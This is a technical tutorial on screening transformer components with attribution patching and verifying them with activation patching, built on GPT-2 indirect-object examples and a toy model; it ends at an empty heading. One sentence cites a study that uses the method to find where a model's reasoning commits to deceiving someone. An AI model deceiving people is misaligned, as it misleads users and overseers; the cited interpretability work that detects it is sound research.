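# Screening model components with attribution patching and verifying them with activation patching

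## Activation patching, its gradient estimate and the two-stage search

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces one part's output with the value that part had on a different input, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much the final answer changes. Because the researcher intervenes only on that part, a change in the answer is causal evidence about it. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a model's internal representations and computations in order to evaluate, predict and control its behaviour.

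Activation patching takes a lot of compute because every part needs its own run of the model, and a large language model can have billions of parts. Attribution patching estimates the results of all those runs from one gradient calculation, with some errors. A two-stage search ranks the parts by this estimate, then uses activation patching to test the highest-ranked ones exactly.

### The parts of a transformer

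A transformer language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one.

The residual stream is the vector that the model carries for each token position from input to output. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds its output to it. It has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing and all layers exchange information through it.

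Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for that pair, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The head sums the values using these weights, and a final matrix maps the sum back into the stream. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

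Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers alternate with the attention layers and work on each position separately. Each MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, applies a nonlinear activation function, multiplies a fixed vector by the result, and adds that vector to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Layer normalization rescales the stream vector to a standard size before each layer, so the influence of one head's output depends on its size relative to everything else in the stream. Gradient estimates can be wrong because layer normalization, softmax and the activation functions are nonlinear.

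### Measuring one effect exactly

The *clean prompt* shows the behaviour being studied. An example is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small performs this task, indirect object identification, which has been a standard test case ever since. The *noise prompt* supplies the replacement activations. Here it is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", where the sensible next word is "John". The *metric* is a single number computed from the output, in this case the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name. The names swap roles in the noise prompt, so the metric should be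 roughly −3.5 there, a difference of about 7 between the two prompts.

A *component* is any internal part whose activation the researcher chooses to replace, such as an attention head or a neuron, often at one token position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a paper from Google DeepMind, give the definitions that the rest of the method relies on. Write $\mathcal{M}(x)$ for the model's logits on prompt $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ for the metric, and $n(x)$ for the activation of component $n$ on that prompt. The effect of $n$ on one pair of prompts is

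$$I(n; x^{\text{clean}}, x^{\text{noise}}) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big).$$

The "do" expression means running the clean prompt while forcing component $n$ to take its value from the noise prompt. The model recomputes everything downstream of $n$, so the effect includes how later layers respond to the change. $I(n)$ is the average effect over a distribution of prompt pairs, and the component's *importance* is the absolute value of that average, $c(n) = |I(n)|$.

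In the running example, one candidate is head 9 in layer 9 at the last position. Wang and colleagues call it a Name Mover Head because it attends to a name earlier in the sentence and copies it to the output. It should copy "Mary" on the clean prompt and "John" on the noise prompt, so patching the noise activation into the clean run should lower the logit difference, making the effect negative. The sign of the effect depends on the metric, but importance ignores it. Kramár and colleagues mostly use the negative log-probability of the correct answer, so damage to the behaviour gives a positive effect in their work.

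The prompt has 14 tokens. The first nine are the same in both versions, and no position can use information from later ones, so every component at those nine positions has the same activation on both prompts and patching it has exactly zero effect. That leaves five positions to test. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so testing every head at those positions takes 720 forward passes, which is easily feasible. Each of its 12 MLP layers also has 3,072 neurons, so testing every neuron at the same positions takes 184,320 forward passes. That is already a lot for one pair of sentences, and GPT-2 Small is tiny by present standards.

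For a larger model, Kramár and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla 70B, which has 2.7 billion neuron components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. This figure follows from the architecture that DeepMind described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The MLP layers are four times as wide as the 8,192-dimensional residual stream, so each has 32,768 neurons, and multiplying by 80 layers and 1,024 positions gives 2.68 billion. At a tenth of a second per forward pass, patching every neuron component one at a time would take about eight and a half years, and averaging over a hundred prompt pairs would take a hundred times as long.

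### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a linear approximation. Hold both prompts fixed and choose a component $n$. Let $f_n(a)$ be the metric on the clean prompt when the component's activation equals $a$ and the model recomputes everything after it. The exact effect is then a difference between two values of one function:

$$I(n; x^{\text{clean}}, x^{\text{noise}}) = f_n\big(n(x^{\text{noise}})\big) - f_n\big(n(x^{\text{clean}})\big).$$

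Write $\delta_n = n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})$ for the shift that the patch makes. A Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

$$f_n\big(n(x^{\text{noise}})\big) = f_n\big(n(x^{\text{clean}})\big) + \delta_n^{\top} \nabla f_n + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta_n^{\top} H_n\, \delta_n + \dots$$

where the gradient $\nabla f_n$ and the matrix of second derivatives $H_n$ both take their values at the clean activation. Subtract the clean metric, keep only the gradient term, and the attribution patching estimate remains:

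$$\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n; x^{\text{clean}}, x^{\text{noise}}) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}}))}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n(x^{\text{clean}})}$$

The estimate multiplies the change the patch makes to each entry of the activation by the slope of the metric at the starting point, then adds up the products. The largest dropped term is usually the one with $H_n$, which grows with the square of the shift. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) therefore predicts the worst errors where that term dominates.

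Three passes through the model provide every term in the formula. A forward pass on the clean prompt records $n(x^{\text{clean}})$ for every component at once, and a forward pass on the noise prompt does the same for $n(x^{\text{noise}})$. The gradients come from one backward pass on the clean run. Backpropagation works back from the metric towards the input, multiplying by the local slope of each operation, and produces the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation in between. Each derivative includes the influence of all later layers. Training uses these derivatives only to compute the gradients of the weights, but attribution patching stores them. Each component then needs only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) implements in a single line of PyTorch.

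A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole estimate takes about as much as four. In *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the technique, Nanda compares this with exact patching on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. A 100-token prompt gives 120,000 combinations of head and position, and exact patching needs a forward pass for each, so the estimate is about 30,000 times faster. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible person would patch whole heads first and split only the important ones by position.

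With several prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues score a component by the average of the absolute estimates,

$$\hat{c}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n; x^{\text{clean}}, x^{\text{noise}})|\,\big],$$

although importance itself takes the absolute value after averaging. If a component has estimates of +2 on one pair and −2 on another, the score is 2, where averaging first would have given 0. The score can only err upwards relative to the other order of operations, so the choice accepts some overrated components to avoid losing others.

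A toy model small enough to check by hand shows what the estimate gets right and wrong. Suppose that four components with activations $a_1$ to $a_4$ determine the metric as follows:

$$\mathcal{L} = 2a_1 + a_2^2 - 3\max(0, a_3) + 0.5\,a_4$$

The function $\max(0, a_3)$ outputs zero when $a_3$ is negative. The clean activations are 1.5, 1, −0.2 and 0.6, so the clean metric is 3 + 1 − 0 + 0.3 = 4.3.

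| Component | Clean value | Noise value | Shift | Slope at clean value | Estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −3.0 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The metric is linear in components 1 and 4, so the estimate is exact for them. For component 2, the metric depends on the square of the activation. The slope at the clean value is 2, so the estimate for a shift of −1.5 is a fall of 3. The metric actually falls by only 0.75, from 4.3 to 3.55, because the curve flattens and turns up again over that shift. Component 3 starts on the flat side of its activation function, where the slope is zero, so its estimate is zero however far the patch moves it. The patch moves it past the bend, and the metric drops by 2.4, more than for any other component.

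### Ranking first, then patching from the top

The two-stage search goes like this:

1. Compute the attribution patching estimate for every component, at a cost of about four forward passes per prompt pair.
2. Sort the components by the absolute size of the estimate. This ranking is the *screen*.
3. Starting from the top, measure each component's effect exactly by activation patching, until the budget runs out. Kramár and colleagues call this step *verification*.
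4. Rank the verified components again, this time by their measured effects, and discard those that turn out to be small.

With 1,000 verifications, the search over GPT-2 Small's neurons in the running example takes about 1,004 forward passes instead of 184,320. The saving grows with the size of the model, because the screen takes four passes however many components there are.

The procedure assumes that a few components produce most of a behaviour. If a behaviour depended a little on each of 50,000 neurons, the thousand top-ranked neurons would explain very little of it, even if the ranking were perfect. The assumption has held up fairly well for the tasks whose mechanisms researchers have analysed so far. The mechanism that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification uses 26 attention heads and involves 1.1 percent of all combinations of head and token position.

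With a budget of two verifications on the toy model, the screen ranks the components 2, 1, 4, 3, so the search runs activation patching on components 2 and 1. Component 2 has an estimated effect of −3 but a measured effect of −0.75, so it is a *false positive*, which took one forward pass to discover. Component 1 has a measured effect of −2, as predicted, and the search wrongly reports it as the most important component in the model. Component 3 has the largest effect of the four, but it is a *false negative* because the screen ranked it last and the search never measured it.

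Verification corrects the estimates only for the components it patches, and it never patches component 3. The output doesn't reveal the omission, because the measured effects are all accurate and would be the same if component 3 did nothing. In a model with four components, one could patch them all. With 2.7 billion, a component whose estimate is wrongly near zero could be anywhere among the billions that nobody will patch, and the screen was meant to avoid patching them all. Nanda concludes that false negatives matter far more than false positives, as do Kramár and colleagues.

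Two other kinds of error do not harm the search. Estimates that are all too large by the same factor do not change the ranking. Nor does a wrong sign, since components are ranked by the absolute size of their estimates, and verification then gives the correct sign.

When the number of exact runs is fixed, false positives use up runs that could have gone to components that matter. If 500 of the top 1,000 components are negligible, half the runs go to them, and an important component at rank 1,200 stays unmeasured. Some false positives may still help a researcher understand the mechanism. For example, GPT-2 Small has backup heads, which take over copying names when the usual heads fail. Nanda observes that their nonlinear responses roughly cancel over the full step from one prompt's activation to the other's, so the exact effect is small, but the gradient reflects a strong response at the start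 of the step, so attribution patching flags these heads.

So the quality of a screen depends on how few important components it misses. Kramár and colleagues traced the false negatives they found to two main causes. One is saturation, in which a nonlinear function is nearly flat at the clean activation, as for component 3. The other is cancellation between positive and negative effects along different paths through the model. They corrected for both and devised a statistical test that gives an upper bound on the effect of any component the search may have missed.

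### Origins in network pruning

Using a derivative in place of an experiment long predates transformers. In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* used one to decide which units to trim from small networks. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a complete pass through the training data for every unit, so they attached an imaginary gate to each unit, open at 1 and closed at 0, and estimated the effect of closing it from the slope of the error at the open position. In one test, only the first of four inputs mattered. Its true relevance was 5.36, but the derivative estimate was 0.46, less than a tenth of that. The estimates for the other three inputs were all within 0.03 of zero, so the derivative was still accurate enough to decide what to trim.

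Researchers used the same approximation again in the 2010s, for convolutional networks. Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015), in *PerforatedCNNs*, used a first-order estimate of the change in loss to choose which positions of an image layer a network could skip. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, scored whole feature maps by the absolute value of activation times gradient. They compared this score with what they called the oracle, which removes each feature map in turn and records the change in loss. They considered the oracle far too computationally demanding for routine use. Their formula is the attribution patching formula with zero in place of the noise activation.

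Mistakes do less harm in pruning, though. Molchanov and colleagues retrained the network between rounds of removal, so it could recover from losing a useful feature map. If an interpretability researcher overlooks a component, no similar step corrects the error, and their account of how the model works will be wrong.

Nanda began the work behind *Attribution Patching* at Anthropic and finished it independently. The post replaced zero with the activation from a contrasting prompt, so the score measures a component's effect on one behaviour rather than its general usefulness. It patches from the clean prompt into the noise prompt, the opposite direction to Kramár and colleagues, so it takes the gradient on the noise prompt. The formula is otherwise the same. Nanda presented the technique as a way to generate hypotheses, and already suggested checking the top N estimates with real activation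 patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, then applied the estimate to the connections between components and pruned the least important ones.

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned Nanda's suggestion into a method with verification as a defined second stage. They judged each way of ranking components by the total number of forward passes it required, counting both those used to compute the estimates and those used to measure components in ranked order until the ones with the largest true effects had all been found. On Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching beat every other approximation they tried, and their corrected version, AtP*, generally found the remaining large components sooner.

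Researchers now use the estimate for much more than sentences about John and Mary. *The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for the sentence at which a model's written reasoning commits to deceiving someone. It uses a deceptive and an honest continuation as the two prompts, ranks attention heads by attribution patching, and then patches activations from the honest continuation into the deceptive one. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) treat verifying the largest estimates as the baseline for judging other uses of a fixed budget. They consider this baseline strong, but point out that the components with the largest effects need not be the ones whose estimates have the largest errors.

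## Choosing the components, prompts and metric

Before running a screen, a researcher has to decide what counts as a component, which noise prompt to use, which direction to patch in and which metric to compute from the output. These choices determine what the search can find, and most of them also affect how accurate the gradient estimate is.

### Component size

GPT-2 Small has 24 layers (12 attention, 12 MLP), so the running example has 120 layer outputs to test, compared with 720 head outputs and 184,320 neurons. Patching 120 layer outputs exactly is quick, so there is no need to estimate the results. A screen saves the most work on neurons, and it also tends to be more accurate for small components. One neuron contributes little to the residual stream, so patching it makes only a small change, and a straight line approximates most curves well over a small change.

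Nanda compared estimates with exact effects on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, one type of component at a time. The two agreed well for head outputs, for the queries, keys, values and attention weights inside the heads, and for the outputs of all layers except the first MLP layer. They agreed poorly for that layer and for the residual stream as a whole. Nanda thinks that the first MLP layer in this model acts as an extension of the token embedding, from which later layers get the identity of each word. No word is halfway between "John" and "Mary", so we have little reason to expect the metric to change linearly between them.

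Attribution patching may agree well with activation patching for whole layers in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two methods layer by layer in two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, attribution patching predicted that "directional" perturbations would have the largest positive effect of any type, but activation patching gave a negative effect. For the other perturbations, the attribution patching estimates were reasonable in early layers and increasingly too small in later ones.

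Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary activation patching for whole layers when the number of runs is manageable. A long prompt may require too many runs, since every layer has an output at every position. In that case, for a single prompt pair, they suggest patching fixed blocks of components together, then testing the components inside the blocks with large effects. For a set of prompts, they suggest subset sampling, which patches random sets of components and infers each component's effect from the averages.

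It often makes sense to start with coarse patches, such as the residual stream at each layer and position, and then move to finer ones, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The coarse results show where the relevant information is, so a researcher can limit verification to the heads or neurons there. The screen takes the same amount of compute at either size. A fine-grained screen also provides coarse estimates, because linear estimates add up. A layer's estimate is the sum of its heads' signed estimates, and a head's estimate is the sum over positions. This works only within one layer, since a head in layer 3 has part of its effect through heads in layer 7, and adding the two would count that part twice. The exact effects need not add up, even within a layer.

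An attention head can be treated as one component or split into its query, key, value and output. Splitting it shows whether the head matters because of where it attends or because of what it copies. Kramár and colleagues use all four. They include the output because some prompt pairs leave a head's query unchanged, and patching the query then has no effect even if the head is important. Queries and keys feed directly into a softmax, so their attribution patching estimates need a separate correction.

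### Freezing layer normalization

Nanda attributes much of attribution patching's trouble with the residual stream to layer normalization. Without the mean subtraction and learned scaling, layer normalization divides a vector by its length, $f(v) = v/|v|$. Making $v$ longer doesn't change the output, so the derivative of $f$ is zero along $v$. At right angles to $v$, the derivative is the same as if the length were constant. The linear approximation based on this derivative is accurate for a small patch, but a patch that replaces the whole stream can change the vector's direction so much that the approximation is far from the true result.

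The proposed remedy is to *freeze* the denominator, which means treating the length as a constant during the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues work out when this helps, using a model that consists of nothing but the division. Choose axes so that the clean vector is $(1, 0)$ and the noise vector is $(x, y)$, and let $r = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$. The true output is $(x/r, y/r)$. The ordinary estimate gives $(1, y)$, and the frozen version gives $(x, y)$. Their distances from the true output are

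$$\epsilon_{\text{AtP}} = \sqrt{2 + y^2 - \frac{2(x + y^2)}{r}}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{frozen}} = |r - 1|.$$

Suppose the noise vector is as long as the clean one but at right angles to it, at $(0, 1)$. The frozen version is exactly right, while the ordinary estimate, $(1, 1)$, has an error of 1. If the patch instead changes the vector only slightly, to $(1.1, 0.1)$, the ordinary estimate has an error of 0.01. The frozen version has an error of 0.10 because it treats the extra length as if it reached the output. Unless $x$ is greater than 1, freezing gives the smaller error whenever the angle between the two vectors exceeds 60 degrees. At smaller angles it often makes the estimate worse. Freezing may therefore help with patches to the whole residual stream, but it will generally harm the estimates for heads and neurons, because patching them barely changes the vector's direction.

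Kramár and colleagues did not test this on real models, and later evidence suggests that the benefit may be small. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalization from the GPT-2 models by replacing the denominator with a fixed average, one normalization block at a time, and fine-tuning the model after each replacement. Another common approximation, which calculates a head's direct contribution to the logits with the denominator frozen, had an average error of 49 percent in the original GPT-2 Small and zero in the modified one. Attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate, which suggests that layer normalization is not the main source of its errors in these models. It is therefore safer to patch large components exactly than to rely on freezing.

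### Neurons before and after the activation function

Researchers can patch either of two values in a neuron: the weighted sum that goes into its activation function or the result that comes out. The choice makes no difference to exact patching, since setting the input to its noise value also produces the noise output. It matters a great deal for the estimate, because the gradient has to approximate the activation function when the component is the input. If the component is the output, both forward passes have already computed the activation function exactly, and the gradient only has to approximate what comes after it.

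Component 3 of the toy model had an estimate of zero, which was the worst false negative in the example. Taking the component after the activation function instead fixes this without extra computation. The component then goes from 0 to 0.8 and the slope is −3, so the estimate is −2.4, which is exactly right.

Kramár and colleagues take neurons after the activation function for this reason. *When Attribution Patching Lies* takes neurons before the activation function in models that use GELU, a smooth relative of $\max(0, a)$. Its error figures for neurons therefore include an avoidable kind of error and are not directly comparable with those of Kramár and colleagues.

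### Connections, features and weights

A researcher who wants to know which components pass information to each other can treat each connection, or *edge*, as a component, rather than each head or neuron. To patch the edge from $n_1$ to $n_2$, the researcher gives $n_2$ the noise value of $n_1$, while everything else that reads from $n_1$ still receives the clean value. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The later head in each pair can receive information through its query, key or value, so there are 28,512 edges between heads, even before separating them by position.

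The gradient estimate for an edge is a dot product of two vectors with as many entries as the residual stream:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n_1 \to n_2) = (\Delta r_{n_1})^{\top} g_{n_2}$$

Here $\Delta r_{n_1}$ is the change in what $n_1$ adds to the stream, and $g_{n_2}$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the stream, counting only the influence that passes through $n_2$. The same three passes as before provide both vectors for every component. Each pair then needs one dot product, so the remaining work grows with the square of the number of components. With $N$ components at each of $T$ positions, $L$ layers and a stream of $d$ dimensions, Kramár and colleagues estimate that this takes about $dT(1 - 1/L)N^2/2$ multiplications. For the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small on the 14-token prompt, that is 120 million, fewer than in a forward pass. Treating every neuron as a separate component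 raises the number to nearly 7 trillion, as many as in several thousand forward passes. Multiplying the weight matrices together in advance cuts the work for pairs of neurons by a factor of $d$, but the products take up 11 times as much storage as the model's MLP weights. Kramár and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find only the largest estimates.

In a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found that the estimated effects of edges explained only 27 percent of the variation in the exact effects and were on average too large by about a factor of two. Nanda had expected a linear approximation to suit edges well because each edge is a very small part of the model. But when Syed and colleagues gradually moved the edges with the most overestimated effects from the clean to the noise activation, the effect levelled off along the way. On two of three tasks, ranking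 edges by the estimates was still better than ACDC, an algorithm that patches edges exactly and prunes as it goes, at recovering the edges that earlier researchers had identified by hand. On the docstring task, running ACDC on the edges that survived the estimate gave better results than the estimate alone, so screening followed by exact patching works for edges too.

Another option is to use features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers often find these features easier to interpret than neurons. The dictionary has many more features than the layer has neurons, but Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with only 10 to 20 active features per token for a layer of 500 neurons. A feature that is inactive on both prompts has an effect of exactly zero, so the number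 of candidates falls by a factor of 20 to 50 and patching all of them may be feasible. Kramár and colleagues considered it an open question whether autoencoders for the largest models could be as sparse without losing too much information.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the method from activations to weights. They keep the prompt fixed and copy one head's or neuron's weights into a base model from a version trained to follow instructions. This tests whether training stored part of the ability in that component, whereas activation patching can single out a head that only passes on a signal from elsewhere. Their metric is the similarity between an internal activation and a direction associated with the instruction. To screen components, they multiply each weight's change by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight and add up the products. They then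 test the top candidates exactly, by copying the weights.

To check the screen, they also ran the exact method on every head and neuron and averaged the results over six tasks.

| Model | Overlap of top 20 heads | Overlap of top 1,000 neurons | Exact run, neurons | Screen, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
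| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

On the largest model, a search that verified only the top 1,000 neurons by attribution patching would miss half of the 1,000 most important ones. The overlap does not measure how far down the list the missed neurons are. Verifying 2,000 neurons would recover most of them if they are mostly just below rank 1,000, but not if they are scattered through the rest of the list.

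### The noise prompt and the direction of patching

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter a sentence about two names, each of which brings out a different part of the mechanism. Applied to the running example, three of them are:

| Noise prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to | Which name is the indirect object, and whether it comes first or second |
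| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the bag to | Which name is the indirect object |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Alice gave the bag to | Whether any name appears twice |

Components that detect English text, or the need for a name, behave the same on all of these prompts, so patching them has little or no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploration, because this makes it easier to tell what each component responds to. Small differences can also shorten the list of candidates. The second noise prompt first differs from the clean one at the second token, leaving 13 positions to test instead of five. All the prompts need the same number of tokens so that each position has a counterpart.

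The screen is less sensitive to a careless choice of prompts. Kramár and colleagues tried a pair of unrelated text fragments and found that attribution patching was only somewhat less effective than on carefully matched prompts. But the results are harder to interpret, because the fragments differ in many ways.

The direction of patching also affects which components are found. This report defines an effect by *noising*, which inserts noise activations into the clean run and shows which components the behaviour needs. *Denoising* inserts clean activations into the noise run and shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two components, A and B, that feed into a third, C. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either one is enough, noising only one has no effect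 because the other still works, but denoising only one restores the behaviour. So noising misses components that can stand in for each other, and denoising misses components that work only in combination.

Attribution patching misses the same components as activation patching. Let $A$ and $B$ be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the noise prompt. If C needs both, its output is $AB$. The slope with respect to $A$ is $B$, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the noise prompt, so the estimate for A is −1 under noising and 0 under denoising. If either one is enough, the output is $A + B - AB$ and the slope is $1 - B$, so the estimate is 0 under noising and 1 under denoising. All four estimates exactly match the effects of actually patching A, so a better estimate would not reveal the missing component in either case. To find it, the researcher has to patch in the other direction or patch several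 components at once.

Noising has a better record than denoising for screening. Kramár and colleagues found that AtP\*, their corrected version of attribution patching, ranked components notably worse under denoising on a set of indirect object prompts in Pythia-12B, and they could not satisfactorily explain why. The problem is not universal, since Nanda got good results for heads in GPT-2 Small with denoising on the same kind of task. Someone who needs denoising should check some of the estimates against exact effects measured by activation patching before relying on them.

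### The metric

Most searches use either the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer or the log probability of the right answer. The logit difference is linear in the model's final logits, so the gradient has one less nonlinearity to approximate. It also stays the same when both answers' logits rise or fall equally. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than any other metric when several disagree. But it requires a specific wrong answer, and some prompts have many plausible continuations. Kramár and colleagues chose the log probability partly for that reason.

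Log probability flattens out when the model is confident. Suppose GPT-2 Small divided all its probability between the two names, with a logit difference of $d$. The probability of the right name is then $p = 1/(1 + e^{-d})$, and the slope of $\log p$ with respect to $d$ is $1 - p$. At the average difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, $p$ is 0.972 and the slope is only 0.028. For a patch that lowers $d$ by 4, attribution patching estimates a fall of 0.11 in log probability, but the exact fall is 0.91. For a patch that raises $d$ by 4, it estimates a rise of 0.11, but the exact rise is 0.03. The screen ranks the two patches equally, although the first has 33 times the effect of the second. The ranking suffers less when all the important patches lower $d$, since the estimates are then too small for all of them. With several prompts, however, the ones on which the model is most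 confident contribute least to the ranking.

The choice of metric may matter less in practice than this suggests. Kramár and colleagues compared estimated and true rankings in Pythia-12B under three metrics and concluded that the method was not sensitive to the choice. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model pushes all the logits closer together. In the running example, setting all the logits to zero would move the difference from about 3.5 to 0, halfway to its value on the noise prompt. Looking at the two logits separately usually reveals such cases.

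Some metrics are unsuitable for a gradient estimate. Accuracy and the rank of the right answer change in jumps, so their slope is zero almost everywhere. Probability depends exponentially on the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the output distribution has moved from the clean one. Syed and colleagues explain that it is zero on the clean run and can never be negative, so the clean run is a minimum, the gradient there is zero, and every component gets an estimate of zero. All of these metrics still work for exact patching, and one verification run can record several of them.

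The metric can also be a quantity inside the model. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses the strength of a sparse autoencoder feature as the metric and screens for the attention heads that drive it. Nanda expects attribution patching to work especially well with internal metrics, because the method's errors grow with the amount of computation between the component and the metric. In a model with a hundred layers, a researcher could first explain a late feature and then use it as the metric for a search through earlier layers.

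### One prompt pair or many

A single pair of prompts is the easiest to set up, and sometimes no natural set of similar prompts exists. But its results include effects of the particular words used. Nanda notes that GPT-2 Small favours "John" over "Mary" by about one logit whatever the sentence, which is a third of the total logit difference. Adding a second pair with the names swapped cancels this bias.

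Kramár and colleagues built one set of 120 pairs from six names and another of 100 pairs that test the choice between "a" and "an". Larger sets take more compute, mainly for verification. For 120 pairs, the screen takes about 480 passes, four per pair, while verifying 1,000 components on every pair takes 120,000. Averaging importance over a set can also hide components that matter only on some prompts. Kramár and colleagues saw a few that responded only to one name, so their average effect was small. Missing these may be acceptable in a search for a general mechanism, but someone investigating why a model failed on one input should search with that input.

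### The importance threshold

Finally, the researcher has to decide how large an effect counts as important. In the toy model, a threshold of 1 makes components 1 and 3 important, and a threshold of 0.5 adds component 2. Setting the threshold in advance lets the researcher say how many important components the search found and whether a component of that size could still be missing. A researcher who sets it after seeing the results may be tempted to put it just below the smallest effect found, which would make the search look complete whatever it missed.

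A natural way to set the threshold is as a fraction of the gap between the two prompts. The gap in the running example is about 7 logits, so a threshold of 5 percent would be 0.35 logits. Switching the metric to log probability would require a new threshold. The threshold also depends on the size of the components, since a single neuron rarely has as large an effect as a whole head. Kramár and colleagues report their results for attention components and neurons separately because they expected effects of different sizes. The threshold should also be low enough to allow for redundancy, because other components can compensate for a patched one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up for about 70 percent of the loss. At that rate, a component that contributed 1 logit would have a measured effect of only 0.3 logits, below the 0.35 threshold.

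## Running the screen and measuring its error

A researcher who has chosen the components, prompts and metric can program the screen in a few dozen lines of code. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the noise prompt and store every component's activation.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, store the activations again and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric and store the gradient with respect to each stored activation.
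4. Subtract the clean activations from the noise activations and multiply the differences by the gradients, entry by entry.
5. Add up the products that belong to the same component.
6. Take the absolute value of each sum, average it over the prompt pairs and sort the components.

The gradient has to come from the run that the researcher will patch, which is the clean run for noising. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* patches clean activations into the noise run, so it takes the gradient from the noise run and subtracts the noise activations from the clean ones, the reverse of the order for noising. Taking the gradient from the wrong run can hide a component completely. For example, if C needs both A and B, noising A has an effect of −1, but a gradient from the noise run gives an estimate of 0.

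Step 5 determines the size of the components. In the running example, the head outputs in one layer of GPT-2 Small form an array of 14 positions by 12 heads by 64 entries. Summing over the entries gives an estimate for each head at each position, and summing over positions as well gives one for each head. Nanda stores the products before summing them, so he can switch between these levels without rerunning the model. The products have to keep their signs when they are summed, because a patch replaces all of a head's entries at once. If a head's output had only two entries, with products of −2 and +1.5, the estimate would be −0.5, but taking absolute values first would give 3.5.

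Two checks catch most programming errors. The first uses the fact that the clean and noise prompts in the running example share their first nine tokens, so every estimate at those positions should be zero, apart from rounding. If any isn't, the prompts are probably misaligned. The second check is to patch a component only 1 percent of the way from its clean to its noise activation and multiply the measured effect by 100. The metric is almost linear over such a small step, so the result should match the estimate. For component 2 of the toy model, the result is −2.98, the estimate is −3, and the exact effect is −0.75. The result matches the estimate, so the code is right, and the estimate differs from the exact effect because the metric curves over the full step. If the result doesn't match the estimate, the likely cause is a bug, such as taking the gradient from the wrong run. This check needs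 32-bit precision because rounding error can be larger than the small difference being measured.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that the screen takes 0.4 seconds per prompt for GPT-2 Small and 3.1 seconds for Pythia-2.8B on a single data-centre graphics card. At those speeds, 120 prompt pairs would take less than a minute on the smaller model and about six minutes on the larger one.

### Averaging over prompt pairs

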